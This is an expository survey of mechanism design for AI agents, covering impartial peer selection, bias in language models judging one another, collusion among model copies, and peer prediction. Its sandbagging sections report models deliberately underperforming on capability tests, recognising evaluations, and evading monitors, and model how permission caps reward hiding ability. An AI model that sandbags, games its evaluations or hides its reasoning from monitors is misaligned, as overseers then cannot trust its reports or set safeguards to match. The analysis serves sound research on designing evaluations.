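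In an *impartial mechanism*, an agent's vote never affects its own chance of selection, which removes the reason to vote dishonestly. The theory assumes that each agent cares only about whether it wins, and gives its honest opinion when its vote can't change that. Agents still have no reason to think hard about their votes, so encouraging that effort would require a separate reward for accurate reports.

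### Two agents that nominate each other

Even with two agents, an impartial rule without randomness can't always pick the agent with the most votes. Suppose A and B vote for each other and the rule picks A. If B withdraws its vote, impartiality means B's own result can't change, so the rule still picks A, even though B has now received the only vote.

A lottery helps, but no impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half as many votes as the top nominee. If two agents, A and B, vote for each other, at least one of them, say B, wins with a probability of at most one half. If B then withdraws its vote, its chance of winning stays the same because the rule is impartial. B is now the only nominee and has one vote, so the winner has at most half a vote on average.

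This argument relies on B's freedom to abstain. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, require every agent to name exactly one other, and still find that no impartial rule without randomness can guarantee both of the following:

- The winner has at least one vote.
- An agent that all the others name wins.

One of Holzman and Moulin's rules ensures that an agent wins if all the others name it. The firm fixes a default agent and ignores its vote. Another agent wins if it gets a majority of the remaining votes, and otherwise the default agent wins, even if it has no votes. A second rule ensures that the winner has at least one vote, because one agent chooses the default by voting for it. But that agent can never win, even if all the others name it. Holzman and Moulin also prove that an impartial rule can't count ballots anonymously, as ordinary plurality voting does.

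### Selecting several agents

The problem remains even when there are many places to fill. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proves that if agents may abstain, no impartial rule without randomness can select a fixed number of agents and guarantee any fixed share of the most votes possible. This is true even if the rule leaves out only one agent.

The proof is easy to follow with three agents and two places. Some agent, say C, misses out when nobody votes. There are four cases in which C abstains and A and B each either name C or abstain. In three of them C is the only nominee, so a rule with any guarantee must select C, and C wins a place three times. A's result can't depend on A's own vote, so the cases in which A wins come in pairs that differ only in that vote, and A wins an even number of times. The same is true of B. The total number of places filled is therefore odd,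 which contradicts the eight places that the rule must fill, two in each case.

A rule can avoid this problem by leaving a place empty or by using chance. Alon, Fischer and colleagues divide the agents into groups at random and fill a share of the places from each group, counting only votes from the other groups so that no agent's vote affects its own group. With two groups this guarantees a quarter of the maximum, and with more groups the guarantee approaches 100% as the number of places grows.

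The method also works for scores, but fixed quotas can exclude good agents when several of the best are in the same group. Aziz and colleagues describe an alternative, Credible Subset, which draws the winners from the top scorers and any agents that could have joined them by withholding their own scores. To keep agents truthful, it must sometimes select nobody. With five places and five reviews per agent, this can happen up to half the time.

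### A random order of agents

For a single winner, the simplest version of the random split tosses a coin for each agent to make it either a voter or a candidate. A lone nominee then wins only if it becomes a candidate and its supporter becomes a voter, which happens a quarter of the time. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, closed the gap between this quarter and the upper limit of one half. Their *permutation mechanism* works as follows:

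1. Put the agents in a random order. The first is the provisional leader, with a score of zero.
2. Take the next agent and count its votes from earlier agents, ignoring the leader's vote.
3. If this count at least equals the leader's score, the agent becomes the new leader. Its score now includes the old leader's vote.
4. Repeat until the end of the order. The last leader wins.

Suppose A names B, B and C both name A, and the order is C, A, B. C starts as leader with zero. A also has zero, because the rule ignores the leader's vote, but a tie is enough to take the lead. C's vote now counts, so A's score is 1. B's only vote comes from A, the new leader, so B has zero and A wins. If the rule had counted A's vote, B would have tied A and taken the lead, so A would have had a reason not to name B.

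A wins in four of the six possible orders, and B wins in the two that start with A. The winner has 1.67 votes on average, or 83% of A's two votes.

The mechanism is impartial because it counts an agent's vote only once that agent can no longer win. The winner always has at least as many votes from agents before it in the order as any other agent has from those before it. This holds even though the mechanism ignores the leader's vote, because an agent that falls short without that vote is at least one vote behind, and the vote could at most bring it level. In a random order, half of the top nominee's supporters come before it on average, so the winner's average total is at least half the maximum.

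The guarantee of one half is for the worst case, a lone nomination. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) shows that the same mechanism guarantees two thirds if every agent must name exactly one other. No impartial rule can guarantee more than three quarters in that setting. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (Bousquet, Norin and Vetta, 2014) gives a rule that comes close to the maximum whenever the top nominee has enough votes. The rule uses the votes of a random sample to estimate everyone else's support, then goes through the remaining agents from the least to the most popular, counting the votes of those it has eliminated.

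### Adding a prediction of the best agents

A firm may already have a prediction of which agent is best, perhaps from an expert or from a language model that isn't a candidate. Cembrano and colleagues study how much such a prediction helps. A rule's *consistency* is the share of the highest vote count it guarantees when the prediction is right. Its *robustness* is the share it guarantees however wrong the prediction is. Always choosing the predicted agent gives a consistency of 100% and a robustness of zero.

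Their rule for one winner changes only the order in the permutation mechanism. The predicted agent gets a fixed number ρ between ½ and 1, and every other agent draws a random number between 0 and 1. The agents are then ordered from lowest number to highest. If ρ is 0.8, each of the predicted agent's supporters has an 80% chance of coming before it, so consistency is 80%. The worst error occurs when the true best agent's only supporter is the predicted agent. That vote counts only if the best agent draws a number above 0.8, so robustness is 20%.

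No impartial rule can have consistency and robustness that add up to more than 100%. To see why, take the pair of agents from before and suppose the prediction is A. If only B votes, A is the best agent and must win with probability at least equal to the consistency. If only A votes, B is the best and must win with probability at least equal to the robustness. An agent's own vote doesn't change its chance of winning, so both conditions still hold when A and B vote for each other, and their chances can't total more than 100%.

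The trade-off between consistency and robustness is better when every agent must cast exactly one vote. Placing the predicted agent last then gives full consistency and a robustness of one half, compared with two thirds for a random order without a prediction.

With two places to fill, a mechanism can use a prediction of the best pair without weakening its worst-case guarantee. Cembrano and colleagues put the two predicted agents at opposite ends of a fixed order, run the permutation mechanism in both directions and select both winners, which may be the same agent. The last agent in each direction has all its votes counted, so the winner in that direction has at least as many votes. A correct prediction therefore gives the best possible total. If the prediction is wrong, each supporter of the most popular agent still comes before it in one of the two directions, so the winners together have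 at least as many votes as that agent. Their total is therefore at least half that of the best pair. No deterministic impartial rule can guarantee more than half, even if it doesn't use a prediction.

For three or more places, the rule creates one group per place, puts one predicted agent in each and assigns the others at random. It then runs the permutation mechanism in each group, counting all votes from outside the group as well. The table shows the guaranteed share of the maximum votes.

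| Places | Same method, no prediction | ρ = ½, prediction right | ρ = ½, prediction wrong | ρ = 1, prediction right | ρ = 1, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 83% | 53% | 100% | 35% |
| 10 | 62% | 95% | 59% | 100% | 53% |

With ten places, a firm that fully trusts its prediction gives up only 9 percentage points if the prediction is wrong. These guarantees are about votes, and Cembrano and colleagues have not yet tested the rules on real language models.

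### How well language models judge one another

An impartial rule is useful only if the votes reflect quality. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, assess one another. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and scored every answer from 1 to 10. This gave 55,440 judgments, excluding self-ratings. The models repeated the scoring under three conditions, which varied whether the answers came in random order and whether the judges could see which model wrote them. The main ranking uses random order and hidden names.

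Margalit and colleagues checked the scores against known answers on two existing benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the correlation between a model's average score from its peers and its accuracy was 0.90, compared with 0.54 for self-ratings. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation for peer scores was 0.87.

Peers were less reliable at scoring individual answers to questions they had written. Across 540 such answers, their scores correlated at 0.52 with the ratings of one human, an author of the study. The 420 questions also contained only 346 distinct tasks.

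The study found several kinds of bias:

- **Self-preference:** most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did.
- **Identity:** showing the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.
- **Position:** when the order was fixed, the first answer scored 0.39 points more than under random order. The same model always came first, so the effect may be partly specific to that model.
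- **Severity:** some judges were much harsher than others. Adjusting for this left the top five unchanged and moved no model by more than two places.

These biases appeared in models that had no reason to manipulate the ranking. Margalit and colleagues describe the models as prompted rather than strategic evaluators, so the high correlations may not last if models start to benefit from ranking well.

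They also note that leaving out self-ratings doesn't make a ranking impartial. Suppose two of the 12 models have average peer scores of 8.1 and 8.0, and the second is one of the first model's 11 judges. If the second lowers all its scores for the first by 2 points, the first model's average falls by 0.18 to 7.92, and the second moves ahead without rating itself. Margalit and colleagues suggest rules based on separate groups as a next step if developers train or prompt models to climb such rankings.

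### Friends, enemies and copies

Impartial rules stop an agent from helping itself get selected, but not from helping another agent. For example, a vendor may enter several copies of one model and gain if any of them wins. The guarantees still hold if agents also want the peers they consider best to win, as long as they put their own selection first, but they fail if agents favour others for reasons unrelated to merit.

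*Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies this problem for cash grants and promotions. A planner wants to choose a qualified agent. The agents all know who is qualified, but the planner doesn't. Any two agents are friends, enemies or neutral towards each other. Each agent most wants to win, and otherwise prefers that a friend wins, then a neutral agent, then an enemy.

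If the planner knows these relationships, it can ask only the agents who are neutral towards a candidate whether that candidate is qualified. It then draws the winner from the candidates whose neutral agents all call them qualified. If every two agents have a neutral peer in common, this always selects a qualified agent when there is one. The planner can also use reports from enemies. An agent that dislikes two candidates equally has no reason to lie about which one is qualified, as long as any chance of winning that its report takes from them goes to a third enemy.

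If the planner doesn't know the relationships and there are at least four agents, no truthful rule always finds a qualified agent. Bloch and colleagues compare two alternatives. The first draws an agent at random and lets it choose a winner other than itself. That agent will choose a friend if it has one, and a qualified friend if possible. The second draws two candidates at random and lets the other agents vote between them. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of being qualified. Picking the winner at random succeeds 30% of the time, and the vote between two candidates succeeds at most 51% of the time. Letting a random agent choose succeeds 66% of the time if everyone has three friends, but only 30% if everyone has one.

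Even when the relationships among agents are known, there may be no truthful rule that always finds a qualified agent. Suppose friends of friends are friends, and enemies of enemies are friends too. If the agents form two hostile camps, such as the products of two rival vendors, no such rule exists. One does exist if the agents come from three vendors and are friends with agents from their own vendor and neutral toward the rest.

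Explicit collusion is a worse problem. Alon, Fischer and colleagues require that no two agents can both gain by coordinating their votes. With ten agents and one place, a rule that meets this requirement can guarantee at most a ninth of the top nominee's votes, while choosing at random guarantees a tenth. Suppose nobody votes. At least two agents then have a chance of at most one ninth each. If those two vote for each other, the rule must ensure that at least one of them gains nothing. That agent's chance stays the same if it withdraws its own vote, so it is then the only nominee and still has at most a one-ninth chance of being chosen.

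A principal can try to make deals between agents difficult. Arbuzov and colleagues propose assigning papers to readers at random, having 20 authors rank each paper and checking how far each reader agrees with the rest, but they have not tested these defences. If a principal knows which AI agents share an owner, it can put them all in the same group so that their votes never count for one another. Copies of a model in different groups can still favour answers in their own style, even when names are hidden. Agreement among these copies is also weak evidence of quality, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

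## Capability tests that an AI system may fail on purpose

A developer can test a new AI system directly instead of relying on the votes of other agents. The audits of self-reported competence guarded against agents that claim too much, but a system may gain by appearing weaker than it is when a high score leads to tighter restrictions. Deliberately underperforming on a test of ability is called *sandbagging*.

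### Scores that decide permissions

Large AI developers publish policies that tie restrictions to the results of capability tests. OpenAI, for example, rates its models' dangerous capabilities and chooses safeguards to match. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report OpenAI released with the models, reports that all three GPT-5.6 models were rated High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

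Two months later, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the restrictions that followed, including stricter isolation, encryption of the model's files, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop its work. OpenAI also planned at first to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers.

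A policy that restricts AI systems according to their capability test scores is a mechanism in which the score serves as the system's report. Suppose a developer gives open internet access to any system that scores below 50 on a hacking test and isolates the rest. A system that could score 80, and whose goals are easier to reach with internet access, does better by scoring 49. The developer has good reason to restrict dangerous systems more tightly, but the same rule rewards them for underperforming on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

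### Evidence of underperformance

Language models can sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when they are told to or given a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI systems, describes two of the main experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without the warning. The first experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction to underperform. The second is closer to a response to incentives, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat.

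Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release and found that the model sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal (*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*). GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and its behaviour depended heavily on how strongly the prompt stated the goal.

OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. This finding doesn't show how often the model would sandbag without being instructed to. In a September 2026 report that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging. That result is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught sandbagging if it had occurred. A summary in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most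 capable GPT-5.6 model, poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

### Evidence that models recognise tests

An AI system usually loses something by underperforming in real work, so it matters whether it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a system gains 10 points by hiding its ability in a test and loses 2 points by hiding it in real work. If it can't tell a test from real work, it gains on average by hiding only when the chance of a test is above one in six. If it can tell, it can underperform in every test and lose nothing in real work. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that developers could use a system's uncertainty about whether it is being tested to discipline its behaviour.

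Models often mention that they may be in a test. According to a figure cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found a rate of 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic decided in 2025 not to publish full results from three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests.

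A model that mentions testing less often may still recognise just as many tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own measurements, which compare how often a model mentions testing in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model brings up testing unprompted and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. The two measures can differ widely. Bergemann and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 can tell tests from real use when asked but rarely mentions testing in realistic tests.

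More realistic tests are only a partial solution. As the UK study notes, some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't give to models yet, so the task itself may be evidence that it is a test.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only a modest effect on its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. The paper proposes an audit that limits a safety claim to what the evidence supports when behaviour in tests and in real use may differ.

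### A system that reports and then acts

Bergemann and colleagues analyse sandbagging as part of a general model of AI agents, published in September 2026. An agent's type combines its preferences, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain, along with its initial beliefs about the world. The principal knows none of these for certain. The interaction has four steps:

1. The agent makes a report. This can be a test score, an answer in an interview or a record of trial work, as long as the principal bases later decisions on it.
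2. The principal recommends a plan, which names an action for each thing the agent might learn. It also sets rewards and forbids some actions.
3. The agent receives private information, such as the nature of a software flaw.
4. The agent acts, and may depart from the plan.

Capability tests are a case of partial verification, because the agent can hide abilities but can't fake them. It can leave a hard problem unsolved on purpose, but it can't pass the test without being able to solve the problem. The same applies to information. For example, a system that reads medical scans accurately can act as if it saw them less clearly.

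The principal has to check jointly that the system is honest in the first step and obedient in the last. Suppose a firm monitors strong systems closely but does not monitor weak ones, since they can do little harm. The table shows the payoff to a strong system.

| | Follows the plan | Does what it prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Shows its strength | 5 | 3 |
| Poses as weak | 4 | 7 |

The system loses 1 point if it only lies and 2 if it only disobeys. If it does both, it gains 2, because it has an ability that the rule for weak systems assumes it lacks.

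Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds in this setting. As in the auction example, the new rule builds in the agent's old strategy, but here it can only recommend actions, which the agent still takes itself. A type that can pose as another can also make every report available to that other type. Any combination of lying and disobeying recommendations under the new rule was therefore possible under the old one, where the agent gained nothing from it.

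### The two cycle conditions

Some plans can't be induced even with unlimited rewards. Bergemann and colleagues give an exact test of whether a plan can be induced when rewards can depend on the agent's report and action but not on the true state of the world. The test has two parts, one for obedience and one for honesty.

The obedience condition concerns an agent that has already reported its type truthfully. Let U(a, s) be the value that the agent itself places on action a after learning s, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the actions that the plan assigns to s₁, s₂ and so on. For every cycle of signals, in which the last is followed by the first,

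sum over k of [U(aₖ, sₖ) − U(aₖ₊₁, sₖ)] ≥ 0.

In words, the agent's total payoff before rewards must not rise if, at each signal in the cycle, it takes the action meant for the next signal. Rewards drop out of the sum because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

For example, suppose a principal wants a small patch for a minor flaw and a full rewrite for a serious one. The system values the two actions as follows:

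| | Small patch | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Minor flaw | 3 | 5 |
| Serious flaw | 2 | 6 |

The sum is (3 − 5) + (6 − 2) = 2, so the plan is possible. A bonus between 2 and 4 for the small patch makes the system choose it for minor flaws only. If the system valued the small patch at 1 for a minor flaw and 4 for a serious one, the sum would be −2 and no bonus would work. The bonus would have to be at least 4 to make the system choose the small patch for minor flaws and at most 2 to keep it from doing so for serious ones.

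The honesty condition applies the same idea to reports. Let Gᵢ(j) be what type i expects if it reports type j and then acts as it likes best, leaving aside any flat bonus for the report. For every cycle of types in which each can pose as the next,

sum over k of [Gₖ(k) − Gₖ(k+1)] ≥ 0.

Here the flat bonuses drop out of the sum. The two conditions are nested because the rewards that keep an agent obedient after a report also determine what an agent could earn by making that report falsely. For a given plan, a computer can quickly check whether suitable rewards exist, but finding the best plan is harder.

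A strong system and a weak one never form a cycle, because the weak one can't pose as strong. The principal can therefore always make the bonus for showing strength larger than the gain from hiding it. The honesty condition matters only among systems that can pose as each other, such as equally able systems with different preferences. Sandbagging becomes a problem when the principal can only permit or forbid actions, not offer a bonus.

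### A cap on what the system may do

In Bergemann and colleagues' model of sandbagging, the principal can only set a cap. An action is a number, such as the amount of money a system spends on a task. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the system sees it but the principal does not. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the right amount. A system with bias b aims too high by b, and a system with ability c can't go above c. Its action is therefore

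the lowest of: right amount + bias, ability, cap.

The ideal cap for a known type is the lower of its ability and 1 − bias. With a bias of 0.1, a cap of 0.9 restrains the system whenever the right amount is above 0.8. The system then spends 0.9, which is the best single amount for those cases because it is the average of the amounts from 0.8 to 1.

Now suppose a system is equally likely to be weak or strong. The table covers two cases that differ only in whether the weak or the strong system has the larger bias.

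| Case | System | Ability | Bias | Ideal cap | Best truthful cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rises with ability | Weak | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bias rises with ability | Strong | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bias falls with ability | Weak | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bias falls with ability | Strong | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When bias rises with ability, the ideal caps reward sandbagging, because the strong system gets a cap of 0.6 instead of 0.5 by posing as weak. A truthful rule can't give the weak system a looser cap than the strong one. The principal could tighten the weak system's cap to 0.5 or loosen the strong system's to 0.6. If the cap is at least as large as the bias, the average loss is

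cap × bias² + (1 − cap)³ / 3 − 2 × bias³ / 3.

Tightening the weak system's cap would raise the loss on that system from 0.027 to 0.046. Loosening the strong system's cap would raise the loss on that system only from 0.083 to 0.088, so the best truthful rule caps both systems at 0.6. The principal would choose the same cap without any test.

If the system is more than 62.5% likely to be strong, the principal should set a common cap below 0.6, even though this hampers a weak system. At 80%, the best common cap is about 0.55.

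The ideal caps would work if the principal could also give a bonus for showing strength. The bonus would have to be worth at least 0.09 to the strong system, on the same scale as its losses, because the system gains that much from the looser cap.

When bias falls with ability, the ideal caps already give the strong system no reason to hide its ability. It gets a cap of 0.9 if it shows its ability and only 0.5 if it hides it. The weak system would like a cap above 0.5 but can't pass the test. The test therefore lets the principal restrain the weak system without restraining the strong one, and cuts the average loss from 0.048 to 0.046.

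### When tests help

Bergemann and colleagues extend this to any number of ability levels. A test lets the principal do as well as if it knew each system's type exactly when the ideal cap never falls as ability rises. This gives two clear cases:

- If bias falls with ability, the test helps fully, because the principal can give every system its ideal cap.
- If bias rises with ability, the test adds nothing, because the best rule does no better than a single cap for all systems.

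In the second case, the principal may not need a test. If the strongest system has an ability of 0.7 and a bias of 0.2, its ideal cap is 0.7, which does not restrict it.

Bias may also rise and then fall. Suppose three equally likely systems have abilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 1 and biases of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The ideal caps are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, so the middle system would pose as the weakest. The best rule gives those two a common cap and leaves the strongest at 0.9. The common cap is

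1 − √(average squared bias) = 1 − √((0.01 + 0.25) / 2) ≈ 0.64.

The test is still useful here, because it identifies the strongest system and lets the principal trust it with more.

These results cover only rules that set an upper limit (caps). More complicated sets of permitted actions can do better, although Bergemann and colleagues found in simulations that caps do nearly as well as the best set.

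### Tests and permissions over time

Developers usually test a system more than once and change its permissions as they go. Tian's framework for this, published in October 2026, builds on Bergemann and colleagues' model, but allows a system's abilities and preferences to change and lets each period's permissions depend on the record so far. The principal may see only the results of the system's actions.

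When a principal deals with an AI system repeatedly, it can motivate the system without a bonus now by promising more freedom later or threatening to reduce it. But a lie can also benefit the system later, so the principal has to consider its effects on the whole relationship. Tian proves that the revelation principle still holds. To rule out every profitable long-term scheme, the principal only has to check that, after every possible history, the system can't gain by lying and disobeying in a single period and then returning to honest, obedient behaviour. This requires either that the relationship has a fixed end date or that payoffs in the distant future count for almost nothing.

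One of Tian's examples deals with sandbagging. A system would rather perform at its full ability if nothing depended on the score, and its cost of underperforming is half the square of the shortfall. But it also values deployment in the next period, and a higher score makes deployment less likely. Its best score is

ability − patience × value of deployment × chance that the score counts × drop in the chance of deployment per point,

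or zero if this is negative. Suppose patience is 0.9, deployment is worth 1, and each full point on the test lowers the chance of deployment by 40 percentage points. A system with an ability of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the result never affects deployment, 0.62 if it counts half the time and 0.44 if it always counts. The more the principal uses the test, the less ability the system shows.

A principal that knew all these numbers could correct for the shortfall, because every system with ability above 0.36 hides the same amount. The correction would not stop the sandbagging, since a higher score would still make deployment less likely. It would also fail for systems with ability below 0.36, because they all score zero.

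Tian distinguishes having information from using it. A principal that commits to its rule in advance is never worse off with a more accurate test, because it can ignore part of the result. But letting more of the result affect deployment can leave the principal worse off, because doing so changes the behaviour that the test measures.

Future deployment can also encourage good performance. In another of Tian's examples, two systems compete for one deployment. Performing at a given level reduces a system's payoff by half the square of that level, and each unit of lead over the other system raises its chance of winning by 40 percentage points. With the same patience and value as before, each system performs at 0.36 instead of zero.

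Another example gives a reason to grant autonomy in stages. The system's type is the value it gets from autonomy, and a system with a high value may claim a low one to pay less for it. To make this less attractive, the principal holds back some autonomy from systems that report low values. If the principal can reward the desired behaviour strongly enough, the amount held back in period t is

k × (1 − initial type) × persistenceᵗ⁻¹,

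where k depends on the costs and benefits of autonomy, and persistence is the share of a system's type that carries over to the next period. With k = 2, an initial type of 0.6 and persistence of 0.5, the principal holds back 0.8 in the first period, 0.4 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Restrictions ease because what the system knew at the start matters less and less. Actual autonomy may still fall in some periods, because the system's type also changes at random.

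### Is the link between bias and ability known?

The principal in the cap model doesn't know how able a system is, but knows exactly how much bias goes with each level of ability. Real developers don't know this, and mistakes about it can increase their losses. Suppose the principal believes that bias falls with ability and sets caps of 0.5 and 0.9, when in fact it rises. Both systems still report truthfully, so the principal can't detect the mistake from their reports. The average loss is 0.094, compared with 0.057 under a common cap of 0.6.

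Evidence on the link between capability and alignment is mixed. OpenAI describes Astra as both more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But it was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of tests limits what its alignment results show. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

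Equally able systems may also have different biases, perhaps because of differences in training. If half of all strong systems have a bias of 0.1 and half have a bias of 0.5, an ability test can't separate them. Asking them doesn't help, since both kinds prefer a looser cap. The principal has to cap all of them at about 0.64, although the ideal cap is 0.9 for the less biased systems and 0.5 for the more biased ones.

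The assumption that a system can't fake ability is also doubtful for some tests. A program that recognises the test inputs, like the one in the billing example, can pass without the ability the test is meant to measure. This is most serious when bias falls with ability, because a weak system could then get the strong system's looser cap.

Conversely, better methods of revealing hidden ability would make it harder for a strong system to pose as weak. If a test reliably identified strong systems, the principal could use the ideal caps even when bias rises with ability. Bergemann and colleagues mention one such method, but they also cite studies in which attempts to reveal hidden abilities often failed.

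### Will the principal keep its word?

In the first cap example, the strong system reveals its ability only because the principal has promised it a cap of 0.6. But once the principal knows the system is strong, the principal would prefer to tighten the cap to 0.5. A system that expects this has a reason to sandbag. The principal could make its promise credible by not testing at all, but developers need ability tests for other reasons, such as preventing misuse by people. This conflict does not arise when bias falls with ability, because the promised caps are then the ones the principal wants to impose anyway.

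Developers change restrictions in response to what they learn. OpenAI strengthened its controls after finding that Astra might reach the Critical level, and paused work that did not meet the new requirements until it did. Such changes may be sensible, but they make it harder to promise a system that a high score won't count against it. Bergemann et al. and Tian both assume that the principal commits to its rule, and Tian leaves weaker commitment to future work.

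### Does the system anticipate the consequences?

In both frameworks, a system underperforms because of the consequences of its score. To do this, it must recognise the test, learn or guess the rule that links scores to consequences, and have goals that those consequences affect. Many of the experiments told models the consequences, so they provide little evidence about whether models would work them out unaided.

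Bergemann and colleagues point out that selection can produce the same behaviour in systems that do not plan ahead. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, of which 60 have a dangerous ability. Six of those 60 score low on the test for some unrelated reason. If the developer discards the 54 that score high and builds on the rest, the share of versions with a hidden dangerous ability rises from 6% to 13%. If later versions inherit this trait and the developer keeps selecting this way, underperformance can become common.

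## Scoring agents' reports against one another

A capability test works only if the tester can recognise a right answer, and often the principal can't. Suppose a firm asks several software agents whether a program contains a security flaw, and nobody at the firm can check their answers. Agents that examine the program will tend to notice the same things, so one agent's finding helps to predict another's. The firm can therefore pay each agent according to how well its report predicts the others' reports, which economists call *peer prediction*.

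### Paying for accurate beliefs about a partner

Peer prediction relies on proper scoring rules, like the one that kept agents honest about their competence when audits were noisy. The outcome to forecast is now another agent's report. Suppose an agent gives probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on to its partner's possible reports, and the partner makes report k. The *quadratic score* is

2·qₖ − (q₁² + q₂² + …).

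If the agent's true beliefs are p₁, p₂ and so on, the score it expects is

(p₁² + p₂² + …) − [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …].

The agent's report affects only the part in square brackets, which is zero if it states its true beliefs and positive otherwise.

Bergemann and colleagues ask each agent only for its type. The mechanism fills in what that type believes about its partner, so the agent doesn't have to state any probabilities. In their example, two agents each have a high or a low type. Half the time both are high. Otherwise exactly one is low, and it is equally likely to be either agent. A high type therefore expects a high partner with probability 2/3, while a low type is certain that its partner is high. The table shows the resulting scores if the partner is honest.

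| Report | Score if partner reports high | Score if partner reports low | High type expects | Low type expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each type expects 2/9 more from the truth than from a lie.

### From honest reports to any feasible rule

The principal in this example wants both agents to take a high action if both are high types, and a low action otherwise. Each agent always prefers the high action, which is worth 1 to it. The principal pays each agent its score, deducts 1 from any agent that takes the high action, and sets an unlimited penalty for departing from the plan. The deduction cancels the benefit of the high action, so only the score influences an agent's report.

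Bergemann and colleagues prove that the same method can induce any rule that asks agents only for actions they can take. It works even if every type can pose as every other, so the principal needs no test of ability. In general, the deduction cancels the preferences of the type that the agent reports, so a liar may still gain something. Let M be the most a liar can gain, and let δ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types. Multiplying the score by M/δ is enough to make honesty the best choice. In the example δ is 2/9, so if M is 1, the multiplier is 4.5.

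The multiplier grows quickly as beliefs become more alike. If one type thinks its partner is high with probability 60% and another with probability 61%, δ is 0.0002 and the multiplier is 5,000. If their beliefs are identical, no multiplier works. This could easily happen with two models that are equally able but have different goals.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unbounded, which is more plausible for training rewards than for money. Limited liability would rule out the penalties. The general reward formula can also depend on the true state of the world, which the principal may never learn.

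The principal must also know what each type believes. If a high type actually thinks the probability that its partner is high is above 5/6, it gains by reporting low. Bergemann and colleagues call their result a benchmark and suggest that it might motivate mechanisms that depend less on the details of agents' beliefs.

### Paying agents to look

The agents in that example already have their information, but agents usually have to spend effort to get it, and could avoid this by reporting at random. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) design payments that motivate agents both to make the effort and to report honestly.

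In their example, two agents label pictures of cats and tigers, which are equally common. Looking at a picture costs an agent 0.1 and gives it the right label 90% of the time. Each agent receives 1 if the two labels agree and loses 1 if they don't. Two agents that look will agree 82% of the time. If the other agent looks and is honest, an agent expects:

- 0.54 if it looks and reports what it sees
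- 0 if it guesses
- −0.74 if it looks and reports the opposite.

A payment of 5/32, or about 0.16, would be enough. An honest agent would then earn 0.1 on average, which just covers the cost of looking. If the principal can't fine agents, it can pay 5/16 for agreement and nothing otherwise, but this costs about 0.26 per label.

The smallest payment fails if the agents are only 80% accurate. They then agree 68% of the time and earn less than 0.06 for looking, so they have no reason to look. A payment of 1 still works at any accuracy above about 66%, which makes it safer for a principal that doesn't know how accurate its agents are.

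A principal could learn this from the reports, but if it pays too little while learning, the agents stop looking and the reports become useless. Han and colleagues' mechanism avoids this as follows:

1. The principal first buys some true labels from an expert and pays agents for matching them. This shows how the agents' honest reports relate to one another.
2. It then stops buying labels and pays each agent by comparing its report with another agent's. The payments include a safety margin for errors in the estimates.
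3. It updates the estimates from time to time, each time waiting twice as long as before. The margin shrinks as the estimates improve.

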